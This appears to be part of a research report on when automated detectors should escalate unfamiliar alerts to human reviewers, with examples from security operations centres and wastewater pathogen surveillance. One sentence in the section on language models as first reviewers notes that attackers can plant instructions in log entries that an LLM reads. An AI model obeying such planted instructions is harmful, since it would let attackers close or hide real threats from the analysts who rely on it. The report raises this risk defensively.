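Suppose 0.5% of past unfamiliar events were harmful. If a new backup program has a 90% chance of being unfamiliar, q is at least 0.45%, even if the classifier gives it a very low harm score.

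The three responses give the following results for invented cases, with an escalation band of 0.01% to 99%. In the second and third cases, an intruder copies files through the company's usual file-sharing service, so the event has only a 1% chance of being unfamiliar. The classifier estimates the probability of harm at 0.05% at night and 0.002% during the day.

| | New backup program (harmless) | Intruder copies files at night | Intruder copies files in office hours |
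|---|---|---|---|
| Range for q | 0.001% to 20%: escalate | 0.02% to 0.1%: escalate | 0.001% to 0.005%: dismiss |
| Novelty score alone | Unfamiliar: escalate | Familiar: dismiss | Familiar: dismiss |
| Combined scores | 0.45%: escalate | 0.05%: escalate | 0.007%: dismiss |

All three responses send the harmless backup program to an expert, which is a benign positive. To avoid this, the system would need information from outside the detector, such as a record that the IT department installed the program that morning. If the program runs on a thousand computers, the system should group the alerts so that one verdict covers them all.

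The novelty score misses both intrusions. The other two responses catch the one at night because the classifier still rates it as slightly suspicious. None of the three catches the intruder who behaves like an employee during office hours, and changing the escalation rule cannot help if every score looks normal.

The combined estimate is the most useful of the three because it responds to both suspicion and novelty, and the operator can weigh it against the costs. But it depends on two uncertain quantities, u and q_n. A novelty score can be used as the probability u only after it has been compared with real unfamiliar events, and q_n comes from past novel events, which may differ from the next one.

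### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Researchers were studying when to decline to decide long before modern OOD detection. Chow wrote about it in a 1957 paper on character recognition and a more general one in 1970, which *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes as one of the first analyses of the trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs. Chow assigns a penalty of 1 to every error and c to every rejection. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is then to reject an input if the probability of its most likely class is no higher than 1 − c.

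For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as rejecting an input when

c ≤ q ≤ 1 − c

If the rejection cost c is 0.2, the system rejects inputs with a q between 20% and 80%. The expected-cost rule gives the same limits when M and F are both 1 and r is c, so it extends Chow's rule to unequal error costs. The cost of rejection can also vary between inputs, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A variable cost suits surveillance, where one case may need a glance at a log and another a week of laboratory work.

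*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the system needs to know only which side of a limit q falls on. When c is 0.2, the limits are 20% and 80%, so the system treats an input at 88% the same as one at 96%. This makes the task easier at those limits, but a surveillance system may have to tell 0.005% from 0.02%, and small errors in the estimate then change the decision.

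Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct for a model that is regularly overconfident about one class, but there is no obvious threshold for an input that belongs to none of the classes.

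With selective classification, the operator makes the same choice by setting the coverage, which is the share of inputs the model decides alone. The operator then uses held-out data to find the confidence threshold that gives that coverage. At 90% coverage, a system with a million events a day would send 100,000 to humans. An operator who knows how many cases the staff can handle may find it easier to set a coverage target than a numerical penalty for each error. But the threshold gives the chosen coverage only while new data resemble the held-out data. A software update that lowers the model's confidence scores could suddenly double the number of escalations.

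Selective classification usually relies on the model's confidence, so it accepts unfamiliar inputs that receive a confident label. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proposes a method that rejects both familiar inputs that are hard to classify and inputs from outside the training distribution, by combining a score for each. One version needs only familiar data, while the other also needs a sample of unfamiliar data. On image benchmarks, both were competitive with methods designed to reject only one of these kinds of input.

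None of these methods considers whether the human will do any better. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an estimate of the human's accuracy. In the basic version, every error costs the same and the system passes a case x to the expert if

P(expert is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

If a model is 80% sure of its label, the alert should go to an analyst who is right about 95% of such cases, but not to one who is right about 70%. When some errors are worse than others, learning to defer means estimating the reviewer's error rates a and b separately for each kind of case and putting them into the formula for the cost of escalation.

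The estimates come from past human decisions, which raises the same difficulty as estimating q. There are no past decisions about a new kind of threat, so the system has to guess how well the expert will judge it. The argument for escalating an unfamiliar case is that the expert can find out more, for instance by phoning the computer's owner. A record of quick verdicts on familiar alerts is weak evidence of that ability.

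Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that a model trained together with its deferral rule can learn too little from the cases it would pass on, and will then handle them badly if the experts are unavailable. They instead train a classifier on all cases and a second model to predict how often each expert is right, then assign the cases within each expert's workload limit. In simulated fraud detection with nine synthetic analysts, their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other approaches.

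Most of this research assumes that an expert's accuracy doesn't depend on which other cases arrive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this with 226 people, who each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when the two kinds were equally common, but only 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. The participants were not astronomers and received no feedback, so security analysts might behave differently, but the result shows that a deferral rule can change the accuracy its designers assumed by changing the mix of cases people see.

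### An experiment with security alerts

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) simulated a security operations centre for 12 weeks. About 400 alerts arrived each hour, and four classifiers voted on how serious each one was. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, each of which took from one minute for a normal event to four and a half minutes for a critical alert.

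Jalalvand and colleagues compared three policies. The first used the classifiers alone. A static deferral policy passed an alert to the analyst if fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. An adaptive policy started the same way but learned from each of the analyst's verdicts which alerts to defer. On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers alone gave the wrong priority to 1,344 of about 8,600 critical alerts, the static policy to 1,154 and the adaptive policy to 197.

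The drop from 1,344 to 197 is less important than its size suggests, because in almost all their errors the classifiers rated a critical alert "high", the next level down, which would still get an analyst's attention. The classifiers alone rated only ten critical alerts lower than that, compared with two under the adaptive policy. On a second dataset, CICIDS2017, the errors were fewer but more serious. The classifiers alone and the static policy each labelled 21 critical alerts as normal, while the adaptive policy labelled none as normal among the alerts it processed.

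However, on CICIDS2017 the analyst's time ran out so often that 37% of critical alerts never reached the adaptive policy and kept the priority the classifiers had given them.

The simulated analyst was also always right, because the researchers used the datasets' correct labels as the verdicts. As they acknowledge, real analysts make mistakes, and this system would store a mistaken verdict and apply it to later alerts. The classifiers trained on part of the same data that supplied the test alerts, and the researchers didn't withhold any type of attack. The experiment therefore supports sending analysts the alerts a model tends to get wrong, but provides little evidence about threats that are new to the model.

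### When experts cannot review everything

The expected-cost rule may escalate more cases than the experts have time for. They should then start with the cases where a review saves the most. With a reliable reviewer, the saving is the cost of the better automatic decision minus the cost of the review:

saving = min[qM, (1 − q)F] − r

Here are six invented alerts, using the same costs as before except for the factory controller, where a missed threat would cost $100 million.

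| Alert | q | Cost of dismissing | Cost of acting | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd command to a factory's safety controller | 0.02% | $20,000 | $9,998 | $9,898 |
| Unknown program sends two gigabytes | 0.8% | $8,000 | $9,920 | $7,900 |
| Probable port scan | 60% | $600,000 | $4,000 | $3,900 |
| New backup program | 0.05% | $500 | $9,995 | $400 |
| Login at an odd hour | 0.02% | $200 | $9,998 | $100 |
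| Almost certain malware | 98.5% | $985,000 | $150 | $50 |

The alert most likely to be a real attack comes last for review, because the system should act on it anyway and a review would rarely change the decision. Sorting alerts by probability of harm would put it first and waste the analyst's time.

An analyst who can review only three alerts should review the top three. The system would choose the same three if it had unlimited analysts but each review cost $1,000 instead of $100. Scarcity therefore has the same effect as a higher review cost, r. The extra $900 is the value of the other case the analyst could have examined in the same time. For an ordinary computer, raising the review cost to $1,000 narrows the escalation band from 0.01–99% to 0.1–90%, so the system dismisses more cases at the bottom and acts automatically on more at the top.

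If some reviews take longer than others, the system should rank cases by how much loss each review prevents per minute. If the reviewer makes mistakes, the system should also subtract the loss expected from those mistakes.

The effective deferral cost changes during the day as the review queue grows and shrinks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies how a language model should share work with busy experts, therefore makes this cost depend on the state of the queue. Alves and colleagues also object to giving each expert a fixed deferral cost, because experts work different shifts and take days off.

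*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated how a shrinking team of analysts affects fraud detection in Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A bank can let a payment pass, block it, or hold it for an analyst for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst reaches it in time, the payment goes through and can't be reversed. One policy used fixed thresholds, sending suspicious payments to analysts and blocking the most suspicious automatically. Another raised its threshold for review as the queue grew, but left all blocking to the analysts.

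| | Six analysts: fraud losses | Six analysts: alerts that expired | Three analysts: fraud losses | Three analysts: alerts that expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds with automatic blocking | 12% | 2% | 32% | 77% |
| Threshold that rises with the queue | 22% | 1% | 31% | 12% |

The losses are shares of the money that victims sent to fraudsters. With no intervention, the figure was 79%.

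With six analysts, the fixed policy did better because it blocked the most obvious fraud without using any of their time. With three, it kept sending them as many alerts as before, and most expired unread. The queue-aware policy sent fewer alerts and got most of them reviewed, so it did as well as the fixed policy but no better. Zeimarani and colleagues did not test a policy that both blocked obvious fraud automatically and adjusted to the queue, although the expected-cost rule suggests doing both.

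The timing of shifts mattered as much as the size of the team. When the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed policy's alerts expired, compared with 2% when the same hours followed the flow of payments. These figures assume that analysts took a median of six minutes per case and stopped between 50% and 85% of the frauds they reviewed, depending on the type. Zeimarani and colleagues had no public data to check either assumption. They also warn that the absolute losses are optimistic, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

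A fixed ranking has another weakness in security and fraud, where the people causing the alerts can adapt. An attacker who learns that analysts never reach alerts about odd logins will attack through logins. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) models the choice of which alerts to review as a game in which attacker and defender respond to each other's strategies, which can include random choices. If lower-ranked alerts have some chance of review, an attacker cannot count on any of them going unread.

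### Improbable cases with severe consequences

The odd login and the odd command to the safety controller have the same 0.02% chance of being harmful, but the command ranks first and the login fifth, only because a missed threat to the controller would cost more. For the controller, the lower limit of the escalation band is $100 divided by $100 million, or one in a million. If no analyst is free, the system should act on the command rather than dismiss it, since acting costs half as much on average.

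The possibility of spread has a similar effect because it increases M. Suppose one infection costs $10,000 and cannot spread. With a review cost of $100, a suspicious sequence is worth an expert's attention if its chance of being harmful is above 1%. Now suppose the number of cases doubles every week and nobody would notice for ten weeks without the expert's review. There would be about 1,000 cases by then, so M would be about $10 million and the lower limit would drop to 0.001%. This assumes that an early warning would prevent nearly all of those cases. If it would prevent only half, the limit would double to 0.002%.

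Taken too far, this reasoning would send everything to an expert, since someone can imagine a catastrophe behind almost any event. One safeguard is to compare the number of threats the system's probabilities imply with the number experience suggests. A system that gives each of a million daily events a 0.01% chance of being harmful is predicting 100 threats a day. If experience suggests there are about ten, its estimates are ten times too high on average, and so is the expected harm from dismissing each event. This check works well for common threats. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no count for comparison, so the operator has to rely on expert judgment for q and should expect the estimate to be very uncertain.

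## How much can human reviewers handle, and how well do they judge?

An analyst who spends six minutes on each alert can review 80 in an eight-hour shift. Many security operations centres receive thousands a day, so analysts have to leave most alerts unread or judge them in groups. The value of a review also depends on how often the reviewer is right, and people make more mistakes when threats are rare.

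### How many alerts arrive

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted 115.6 million network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. This American research centre has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. Its monitoring software raised about 135,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022, after the team had improved the rules. An automatic system handled 45% of those 25,000, mostly by blocking the addresses they came from, which left the analysts about 13,800 a day.

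At six minutes each, 13,800 reviews would take 1,380 hours. Nine people working eight hours each supply 72 hours, enough to review about one alert in 19. Analysts can dismiss many scanning alerts at a glance, which reduces the shortfall, but the count leaves out alerts from individual computers and commercial tools, which increases it.

Alert volumes vary too much between organisations for any one security centre to be typical. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) used data from a security team that monitors several clients. One client, a large educational institution, had about ten times as many internal addresses as another, a medium-sized IT company, but produced about 56 times as many alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, notes that no standard benchmark exists. It cites reports ranging from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand,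 and one source that puts the median organisation at about 100.

Alert counts vary partly because studies count at different stages. *SherAgent* (2026) counts only the high-priority alerts left after filtering and removing duplicates, and still reports hundreds a day. Analysts in its user study needed 10 to 20 minutes for each. At 15 minutes each, 300 such alerts would take 75 hours, or a full day's work for about nine analysts.

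The most familiar figures come from Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection products. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, quote its 2023 results of 4,484 alerts a day, of which analysts could not deal with 67% and considered 83% false. Vectra surveyed 2,000 analysts, according to Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023). Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* reports 3,832 alerts a day from the following year's survey. These figures are analysts' own estimates, gathered by a vendor with an interest in the result, so they are weaker evidence than a count from logs, especially for the share left unexamined.

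### What the false alarms are

The 83% figure also gives little indication of why the alerts were false. Yang, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of each of the 14.4 million alerts in their second period.

| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Attack that succeeded | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27% |
| Benign positive | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Their term for the third row is "benign triggers", such as a correct alert about a weak encryption key on a machine that is about to be retired. Practitioners described the same pattern in *99% False Positives*, for which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 of them and studied the views of 21 in more depth. The participants reported high false-positive rates but attributed most of the cases to legitimate activity that did match a rule. A more accurate detector would still flag such activity unless the organisation recorded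 that it was permitted.

The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts, and a single intrusion in November 2021 triggered 1,101 of them. The rate per alert is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks took place. Of the 11 successful attacks that overlapped with the alert data, four were undetectable from network alerts, so more review capacity would not have helped with them.

### Why delays grow near full capacity

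A reviewer can be fast enough on average and still fall far behind. Suppose one analyst reviews alerts in order of arrival and takes six minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around their mean. The mean time from an alert's arrival to its verdict is then

T = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the mean review time and ρ is utilisation, the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up.

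| Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

When several alerts arrive together, a queue forms, and the analyst can clear it only in spare time. An analyst who is busy 90% of the time has six spare minutes an hour, and one who is busy 95% of the time has three. One extra alert every two hours is enough to move from 90% to 95%, and it doubles the mean delay. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean delay would still almost double, from 33 to 63 minutes. Above ten alerts an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

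A few difficult cases can overload an analyst who seems to be coping. An analyst who receives nine alerts an hour and spends six minutes on each is busy for 54 minutes of every hour. If one alert in 20 is unfamiliar and takes an hour to investigate, the average review takes 8.7 minutes, and each hour brings about 78 minutes of work. A manager who plans for unfamiliar cases therefore has to leave analysts spare time that looks wasteful on an ordinary day.

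Staffing adds to the delay at night. At the supercomputing centre, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. In the November 2021 intrusion, the attacker connected to a database server at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert came two minutes later. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11, by which time the server had raised about 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine at the centre over four hours.

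### How often are analysts right?

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre. Each had 30 minutes to judge six past cases from the centre's own network, using their normal tools. Two cases were real threats and four were false alarms. The analysts classified the case correctly in 60 of 72 judgements (83%), but both classified and explained it correctly in only 22 (31%).

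One false alarm came from the company's own vulnerability scanner. All 12 analysts judged it correctly, and eight used the database listing the company's machines to explain why. Another came from ordinary activity by software developers. Eleven analysts judged it correctly, but only one could explain why, and some said it had simply felt normal. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted a good explanation.

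If blank answers count as mistakes, the analysts missed 21% of the real threats and misjudged 15% of the false alarms. At those error rates, and with the costs from the previous section's example, an alert would be worth escalating only if its probability of harm were between about 0.2% and 3.9%. The rates are rough because the test had only two real threats and a tight time limit. The paper also scores one case as a false alarm but calls it a true alarm in a footnote.

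The analysts' sense of what is normal worked fairly well on these cases, which came from a network they knew. It is probably less useful for a new kind of attack, or for harmless software that nobody there has seen before.

### When threats are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

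Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips by people who had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". When they let participants correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then allowed corrections in a harder search of simulated luggage X-rays, and participants still missed many of the rare targets.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when half of the cases they read had cancer.

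Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people can still see rare targets but demand more evidence before they answer "yes". They make fewer false alarms but miss more targets. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped participants keep a better threshold for answering "yes" afterward. A security team could try the same with simulated attacks, though reading logs differs from searching images. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people recognised fewer galaxies of the rarer type, which suggests that the effect also occurs in tasks other than searching for hidden objects.

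Accuracy measured in a balanced test therefore flatters a reviewer, and an upper limit for escalation based on it will be too high.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It can make people miss what the machine misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Volunteers with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while those without an aid responded to 97% of the same events.

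Automated advice can also lead people to the wrong answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to read, with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for the most experienced readers, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

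Repeated false alarms reduce reviewers' attention. Conklin and colleagues cite research from hospitals in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and staff responded more slowly to real ones. Security teams call this alert fatigue. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list the habits that analysts develop as a result, including skimming by severity and suppressing whole types of alert.

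Reviewers can reasonably ignore a type of alert that has always been harmless, but they would then miss a real attack that triggers it. This risk is especially high for OOD alerts because most unfamiliar events are harmless. A team could easily start to assume that any unfamiliar event is just new software.

### Why novel cases are harder

An analyst judging the first alert of its kind has no similar cases to recall, and the written procedure may not cover it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a 14-month field study at a university's security operations centre, found that analysts had to combine formal procedures with local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts. Analysts have less of that local knowledge when a pattern is new.

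A low energy score is of little help to the analyst because it indicates that a connection matched no known class well, but not whether its destination, timing or size was unusual.

Reviewers may lack context because it is hard to find or because nobody has recorded it. Participants in the study by Moosmann and colleagues often complained of missing information, such as who owned an address or what a machine was for, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database. The database might have no entry, however, for a device installed on the morning of the alert.

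Such cases can also require several people. At the supercomputing centre, at least two analysts worked on 65% of the successful attacks whose reports named the investigators. Investigations of attacks after 2016 with usable dates took 53 days on average. These figures describe full investigations of break-ins, so a first verdict should come much sooner. Even so, a system that allows six minutes for every escalation will cut some reviews short.

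### What an escalated alert should carry

The best performers in the study by Moosmann and colleagues compared several log fields, checked them against the database and looked for related events. The surveillance system can do much of that work before a reviewer sees the alert. An alert about the accounts computer that sends two gigabytes at three in the morning might include the following (invented) evidence.

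| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| What is unusual | The destination is new, and the volume is 40 times the computer's usual night-time traffic |
| Closest familiar case | Last month's backup, which went to an internal server |
| Machine and owner | A payroll computer, with its user's name and phone number |
| Recent changes | No record of new software this week |
| Related events | A login from another country 20 minutes earlier |
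| Original record | Full addresses and times, so that the analyst can check the summary |
| Options | Isolating the computer until morning would not delay any payments |

The first row needs care because a method that names the most unusual feature may pick one that is irrelevant to the danger, and the detector's features may not include the relevant difference. The closest familiar case can also mislead, since a classifier may rate two events as similar when an analyst would not. Facts from outside the detector, such as the missing installation record, are more useful for telling a new backup program from an intruder.

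### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

The evidence that explanations improve reviewers' verdicts is weak. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of people and the system working together.

A reader can easily find an explanation clear and useful when the judgement behind it is wrong, so favourable user ratings do not show that a tool judges well. Ndichu and colleagues describe LogPrompt, a tool that uses a language model to explain computer logs. Six experts rated the usefulness and readability of its explanations between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5. In a separate test of anomaly detection, however, its F1 score was no higher than 0.45.

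Chowdhury and Tanvir report that a badly matched confidence display greatly increases missed attacks, but they simulated the analysts' response. The simulated analysts escalated an alert only if the displayed confidence was at least 70%, compared with 50% in the baseline. If the scores stay the same, a higher threshold can only add misses, so the result follows from the assumed behaviour and cannot show how real analysts would react.

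Showing a calibrated probability still makes sense for familiar alerts. For an unfamiliar alert, the probability may have no basis in past cases, and telling the analyst that no comparable cases exist would be more useful.

### Grouping and ranking alerts

Most proposed remedies have had little testing in practice. Of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, only nine had evidence from a working security operations centre, and four of those nine came from some of the survey's own authors. Of the remaining studies, 65 used public benchmarks and 13 relied on simulations or other limited evidence. Only one of the 87 tested its method in more than one environment.

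Grouping similar alerts has some of the better evidence for reducing reviewers' workload. DeepCASE, a system that van Ede and colleagues tested on real company data in 2022, clusters similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole cluster at once. According to the survey, it cut the workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. It saves less work on new patterns because it needs past examples to form clusters. If it puts a new attack in a cluster judged harmless, the attack is labeled harmless too.

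Grouping can also remove evidence. The supercomputing centre's software combined many scans from one address into a single alert and dropped the list of targets. Yang, Chen and colleagues could identify the targeted machine for only 52% of alerts. To identify more targets, they had to search connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

Risk-based alerting ranks an alert partly by what else is happening around it. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) combined five signs of risk: an alert's severity, the number and variety of alerts on the same machine, how rare the alert type was, and how irregularly it occurred. Across eight datasets, the combined ranking had a mean AUROC of 92%, compared with 72% for severity alone. In the dataset with the smallest share of real attack alerts, an analyst who read the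 top 10% of the combined ranking would have seen 43 of the 44 attack alerts, compared with about 29 under the severity ranking.

That version used alerts from both before and after the one being ranked, so its ranking would arrive at least half an hour late. With only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 75%, barely better than ranking by severity. No analysts took part in the study. Only one dataset contained real company activity, and even there the researchers simulated the attack.

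Rarity did no better than chance overall. With a one-day window, its mean AUROC was 48%, but individual results ranged from 2% to 99%. It failed completely where the attack produced most of the alerts, which is uncommon in a real company, but it also failed, with an AUROC of 40%, in a dataset where only 3% of alerts came from attacks. The strongest single sign was several different types of alert on one machine within an hour. An attack that produces only one strange alert would score low on this measure, so a team that ranks alerts this way needs a separate route for unfamiliar ones.

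### A second reviewer

The results from Moosmann and colleagues give a rough idea of how a second reviewer would change error rates. Suppose two of the 12 analysts judge each case separately, and the team treats it as a threat if either of them does. Averaged over all 66 possible pairs, the team would miss a real threat 3% of the time, compared with 21% for a single analyst. It would mistake a false alarm for a threat 27% of the time, compared with 15% for a single analyst.

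This calculation uses only two threats, both fairly recognisable. Analysts with the same training may miss the same new kinds of threat, in which case a second analyst's opinion adds much less. Someone with different knowledge, such as the administrator of the affected system, may be a better second reviewer than another analyst.

Double review also doubles the work. In the queueing example, it would raise utilisation from 45% to 90% and the mean time to a verdict from 11 minutes to an hour. It is therefore best reserved for cases where a missed threat would be very harmful.

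### Language models as first reviewers

In a field study, *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst a month. This is a more modest role than reading every alert, gathering evidence and closing the obvious false alarms, all of which a language model could do.

As Ndichu and colleagues summarise the results, the largest group of queries, 31%, dealt with understanding, analysing and generating commands, and another 22% with writing or editing text. Analysts used the model mainly to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions themselves. Only some became regular users. The study covered one organisation and did not measure whether the model made verdicts more accurate.

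Microsoft did measure accuracy, in a randomised trial of its own Security Copilot with 149 novices. With the assistant, the novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. The trial was unblinded, and nobody has independently replicated it. Both studies used GPT-4, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Both also tested assistants for human analysts, so neither measured how often a model closing alerts on its own would miss a real threat.

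Over-reliance on language models was a central concern among the 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The paper also cites earlier findings that these models can overlook important details and give plausible but wrong advice. An attacker may also be able to exploit the model by writing instructions into a log entry that it will read. Letting the model collect evidence for every alert carries less risk than letting it close alerts, as long as analysts can open the original records.

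### Does the first filter discard what is new?

Any filter that screens alerts before they reach analysts can remove a new threat without anyone seeing it. Engineers commonly train such filters on analysts' past verdicts, so the filter will probably suppress a new attack that resembles alerts analysts used to dismiss.

The usual performance target can hide a filter's failure to catch new kinds of threats. Ndichu and colleagues say that production filters typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of real threats. If only 1% of the threats in the test data are of a new kind, a filter can discard all of them and still meet the target. In Zaro's experiment, the best detector missed 24% of attacks from unseen families, which suggests that such losses could be large, although the experiment tested detectors of network attacks and not alert filters.

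Unsupervised filters pick out alerts that differ from the rest, without needing past verdicts. They are more likely to keep something new, but Ndichu and colleagues note that these filters cannot distinguish a new threat from a new harmless event. Both then go to the analysts, who may not have time to review them.

A safer design suppresses an alert only if it looks harmless and closely resembles past harmless cases. Unfamiliar alerts bypass the filter and go to a separate queue with its own reserved reviewer time, so routine alerts cannot use up the time needed to review them. The design still fails when a new attack wrongly receives the familiarity score of an ordinary event.

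A permanent exclusion is harder to correct than a bad ranking. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triage, which deals with the alerts a rule produces, from narrowing the rule itself. Suppose a team tires of alerts about large transfers from its backup server and excludes that server from the rule. If an intruder later uses the server to send out stolen files, the rule will produce no alert for a filter to rank or an analyst to review.

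## How are unknown sequences reviewed in pathogen surveillance?

Laboratories that search sewage for new pathogens are as short of reviewers as security teams are, and they have far more data. A single wastewater sample can yield a billion fragments of genetic code. Almost all come from harmless organisms, and it can take an expert to judge whether an unusual fragment comes from a dangerous virus, a vaccine or a contaminated test tube. SecureBio Detection, a Massachusetts nonprofit called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until March 2026, has published figures on how it handles such cases.

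### Sequencing everything in a sample

Most tests for infection look for a particular pathogen. A PCR test, for example, copies a chosen stretch of one virus's genome, so it cannot find a virus that nobody thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads genetic material from everything in the sample, as Cooke explains in *Preparing for the unknown*, and software then identifies the organisms it came from. The method helped virologists identify the COVID-19 virus in late 2019, according to *Genetic breakthrough that identified COVID-19 now unearths elusive infections* (2026).

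Sewage is a convenient sample because it covers a whole city, including people who never see a doctor. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a sewage monitoring network run by SecureBio and its partners. Between December 2023 and December 2025, CASPER collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. Sequencing them produced 1.2 trillion read pairs, each made by reading one genetic fragment from both ends. England is expanding a similar programme called PRISM. The country's health security agency, UKHSA, says PRISM could detect previously unknown pathogens as well as familiar ones.

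The drawback of sewage is that it dilutes a virus's genetic material, which leaves reviewers very little to examine early in an outbreak. In 2024, the Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that if 1% of a city's people caught COVID-19 in a given week, about one fragment in 7.7 million would come from the virus. A sample of a billion fragments would then contain about 130 from the virus. If only 0.01% of people caught it, there would be one or two, each covering about 200 of the virus's 30,000 bases, the letters of the genetic code.

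### From flag to verdict

SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes two ways to flag a sequence. If the data contain a known pathogen of concern, such as measles, the system automatically raises an alert. To find engineered viruses, it looks for fragments in which part of a human-infecting virus is joined to something else.

The group also tried growth detection on 84 billion read pairs from one city and found growing organisms, but so many short sequences were growing exponentially that the software could not piece them all together. In the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), the group said it would focus on other methods it could use sooner.

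A flagged fragment is often too short to show which organisms it came from or what it does. The next step is to recover the sequence on either side of it, using the program described in *Outward Assembly* (Fields, 2025). The program searches billions of other read pairs for any that share a short run of bases with the fragment, and joins the matches to it to form a longer sequence. It repeats the search with each longer sequence until the sequence stops growing. A flagged organism usually accounts for far less than one read in a million, so the program ignores nearly all the data and can finish in under an hour.

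The longer sequence may still be unreliable. Assembly programs commonly require three reads to cover each stretch, which removes most random sequencing errors, but a rare organism may have only one. Outward assembly starts with strict settings and loosens them if the sequence stops growing, so an analyst may have to judge a case partly on stretches that could contain errors.

Fields (2025), in *Evaluating Outward Assembly on a Surprising Junction*, follows the review of one flag. The system had found a fragment of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, attached to a synthetic sequence. The program searched 22 billion read pairs and produced a first result after 30 minutes and a final one after 113, for about $19 in computing. In the longest result, 959 bases of the synthetic part matched a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes, and were 99.4% identical to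 it. The laboratory that processed the samples was working with both that plasmid and SARS-CoV-2. A search of 171 billion read pairs found the junction between the two sequences only in the few samples where it had first appeared, and Fields concluded that it was almost certainly contamination.

The sequence alone could not have settled this case, because either contamination or deliberate engineering could produce a plasmid attached to SARS-CoV-2. The deciding fact was what the laboratory had been working on. It also matters which samples contain the junction. Contamination is likely if the junction turns up in sewage from several cities that one laboratory processed. If several laboratories find it in sewage from one city, it was more likely there before the samples reached them. The program did not track which samples its reads came from, which Fields said had made the investigation harder.

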